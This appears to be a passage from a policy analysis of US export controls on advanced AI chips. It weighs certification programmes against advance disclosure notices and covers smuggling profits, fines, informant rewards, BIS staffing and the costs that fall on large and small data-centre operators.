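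A notice about a sale costs very little to write, while a certification application or a report on a company's whole computing programme costs much more. Waiting can cost more than any of them. If the Malaysian operator's 500 servers sat in a warehouse for a 25-day notice period, the operator would lose up to $4.8 million in rent. But the seller could file the notice as soon as it had the order, and if the servers took two months to build, the notice period would cause no delay.

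### The profit from lying

Smuggled chips sell in China for more than the same chips cost in the United States. In June 2023 Reuters found Nvidia A100s on sale in Shenzhen for about $20,000, roughly twice the usual price. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that servers with eight of the newer B200 chips cost about 50% more in China than similar machines in the United States.

If the operator bought its 4,000 chips for $125 million and resold them at a 50% premium, it would make $62.5 million before paying for transport and bribes. American law lets BIS fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, in this case $250 million. The operator would break even if the chance of paying that fine were 25%, or 50% at a 100% premium.

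The deterrent is inadequate, even though Epoch AI's middle estimate that 25% of diversions come to light makes it look nearly adequate. After a press report about a suspected diversion, officials still have to find the company, prove what it did and collect the fine, perhaps from abroad. Maximum fines are also rare.

Fines hardly matter to a company with almost no assets, such as Hao Global. A $250 million fine would have cost it only what it had in the bank, so lying would have been profitable for the company itself however likely it was to be caught. The remaining deterrent is prison for the people behind it, up to 20 years for each violation, which works only if they are somewhere American or friendly police can arrest them. This is a good reason to prefer checks that stop the servers from leaving.

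Putting the duty on a company with more to lose also helps. The November 2026 rule does this by making suppliers keep records of a data centre's customer checks (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A large server maker that ignored this duty would risk its whole export business for one sale. An employee on commission might still take the risk, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro.

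An authority can also raise the chance of detection by requiring both the seller and the importer to file a notice. If comparing each notice with other records had a 15% chance of exposing the lie, checking both would have nearly a 28% chance, provided that the two checks failed for unrelated reasons. Most of the gain would disappear if a smuggler controlled both companies.

Insiders may be a better source. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in a February notice that voluntary disclosures and reports from people with direct knowledge let it investigate faster and with more accurate information. A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. An informant would receive at least $25 million from a $250 million fine, which might well tempt a warehouse worker who had seen someone move serial-number stickers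 to report it.

If better enforcement lets fewer chips through, the ones that still get through will sell at a higher premium, and lying will become more profitable. Officials would then need a higher chance of detection to keep the same deterrent. Allowing more legal sales to China would lower that premium, but it would also give China some of the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it.

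### Who pays

| | Audited-partner programme | Advance disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | Security and audits, much of which it already pays for | Software that files notices; risk of leaked customer data |
| Small operator | Similar fixed costs spread over far fewer chips | A few hours per order, plus any delay |
| Host government | Promises to Washington; access for American inspectors | A system for receiving notices; staff to visit addresses |
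| BIS | Vetting and repeated visits | Reading notices, following them up and some visits |

The November rule also imposes obligations on foreign operators, as WilmerHale points out, so a Malaysian operator must pay to check its tenants even if it never sought an American certificate.

Host governments face political difficulties as well as financial costs. Malaysia would have to let American officials inspect buildings where about half the capacity serves the Chinese market, and Chinese investors might go elsewhere. If it refused, licences for its operators could become harder to get.

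BIS has a small budget for covering every kind of controlled export. It received about $191 million a year from fiscal 2023 to 2025 and about $235 million in 2026. It makes more than 1,000 checks on buyers abroad each year, but in early 2025 it had only about a dozen export control officers overseas, one of whom reportedly covered all of South-east Asia and Australia.

That is too few for this job, but hiring more would be cheap. Malaysia has 55 operating data-centre projects. At the 50% audit rate from Bakshi and Gans's model, BIS would visit about 28 a year. If two inspectors spent a week on each visit, the work would take 56 working weeks, or a little more than one full-time job. In the invented example of 10,000 notices a year, reading each for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, or about three jobs. Spending a week on each of 200 investigations would take another four or five. Even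 ten extra people at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million, or 2% of the price of one 4,000-chip order.

The harder problems are getting permission to enter the buildings and keeping technically skilled staff when AI companies pay much more.

### How a reward shrinks

The value of a certificate is how much better an authority treats members than non-members. BIS can therefore reduce that value by treating non-members better, without changing the certificate.

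In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the licence requirement for most foreign buyers (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026). An operator that needed no licence had little reason to open its records to avoid one. The November 2026 rule restored the requirement, which made certification valuable again, but on the same day BIS abolished certification for data centres.

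Exemptions have the same effect. American-owned buyers in the five countries already need no licence if their suppliers report the sales. The big American cloud companies, which could pass an audit most easily, would gain little from a new certificate there. The programme would attract mainly local and other foreign operators, and the best-run data centres in Malaysia might never join. A government that wants everyone inspected would have to make the exemption depend on inspection.

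The list of approved chip designers is at the opposite extreme, because some designers can lose access to their foundries if they aren't on it. Companies will therefore put up with a lot of inspection, but dishonest ones will also try harder to get in.

### A status that officials can take away

The power to withdraw a certificate is useful only if companies that follow the rules expect to keep theirs. Suppose an operator spends $3 million to qualify and then gains $1 million a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that Washington ends the programme for reasons unrelated to the operator's conduct, the operator can expect about ten years of benefits, or $10 million, and should join. If the chance is 50%, it can expect about two years, or $2 million, and should stay out.

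The same figures determine how much the threat of withdrawal deters cheating. An operator that expects ten more years has about $10 million to lose if inspectors catch it renting to a forbidden customer. One that expects two more years has $2 million to lose, and may decide that the forbidden customer's money is worth the risk.

BIS has given companies reason to expect these arrangements to be short-lived. Samsung and SK hynix lost their status in China without any accusation of diversion, and the data-centre programme lasted barely two years. A government could reduce the problem by promising a fixed term, such as five years, with early withdrawal only for misconduct or a defined emergency. It would give up some freedom to change policy, which matters when chips and relations with China change so quickly. The government could also pay part of the cost of qualifying and recover the money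 from companies that cheat.

### Large companies and small ones

Suppose certification costs $1 million a year, whatever the size of the data centre. That is less than 1% of the $125 million that the operator with 4,000 chips paid for them, but 16% of the roughly $6 million that a smaller operator's 200 chips are worth. A 90-day wait for a licence would cost the small operator at most $864,000 in rent, less than certification would, so it would be better off waiting. Certification would save the large operator up to $17 million in rent.

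A large company might favour certification even if certification did nothing for security, because the company would get chips sooner than smaller competitors. It also probably has many of the required controls already, and staff who can help officials write the standards. In February 2025, Microsoft took a position consistent with this when it asked the Trump administration to keep the AI Diffusion Rule's security requirements but drop its limits on how many chips many countries could buy. Microsoft may still be right about security, but officials should be careful about taking a large company's support as evidence that the costs are reasonable for everyone.

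Disclosure is easier on small companies, because the work grows roughly with the number of orders. A company that sells ten servers a year files a few forms. Large sellers can automate the work, so they still have some advantage.

Three changes could make certification cheaper for small operators. An auditor could certify a whole building, so that its tenants shared the cost of guards and cameras, though each tenant would still need checks on its own servers and customers. A government could charge fees per chip. It could also let the smallest operators assess themselves, as the Defense Department has let many contractors do since they complained about the cost of outside assessment. Self-assessment would encourage smugglers to split their orders among small front companies, so officials would still need sales reports to add up the orders.
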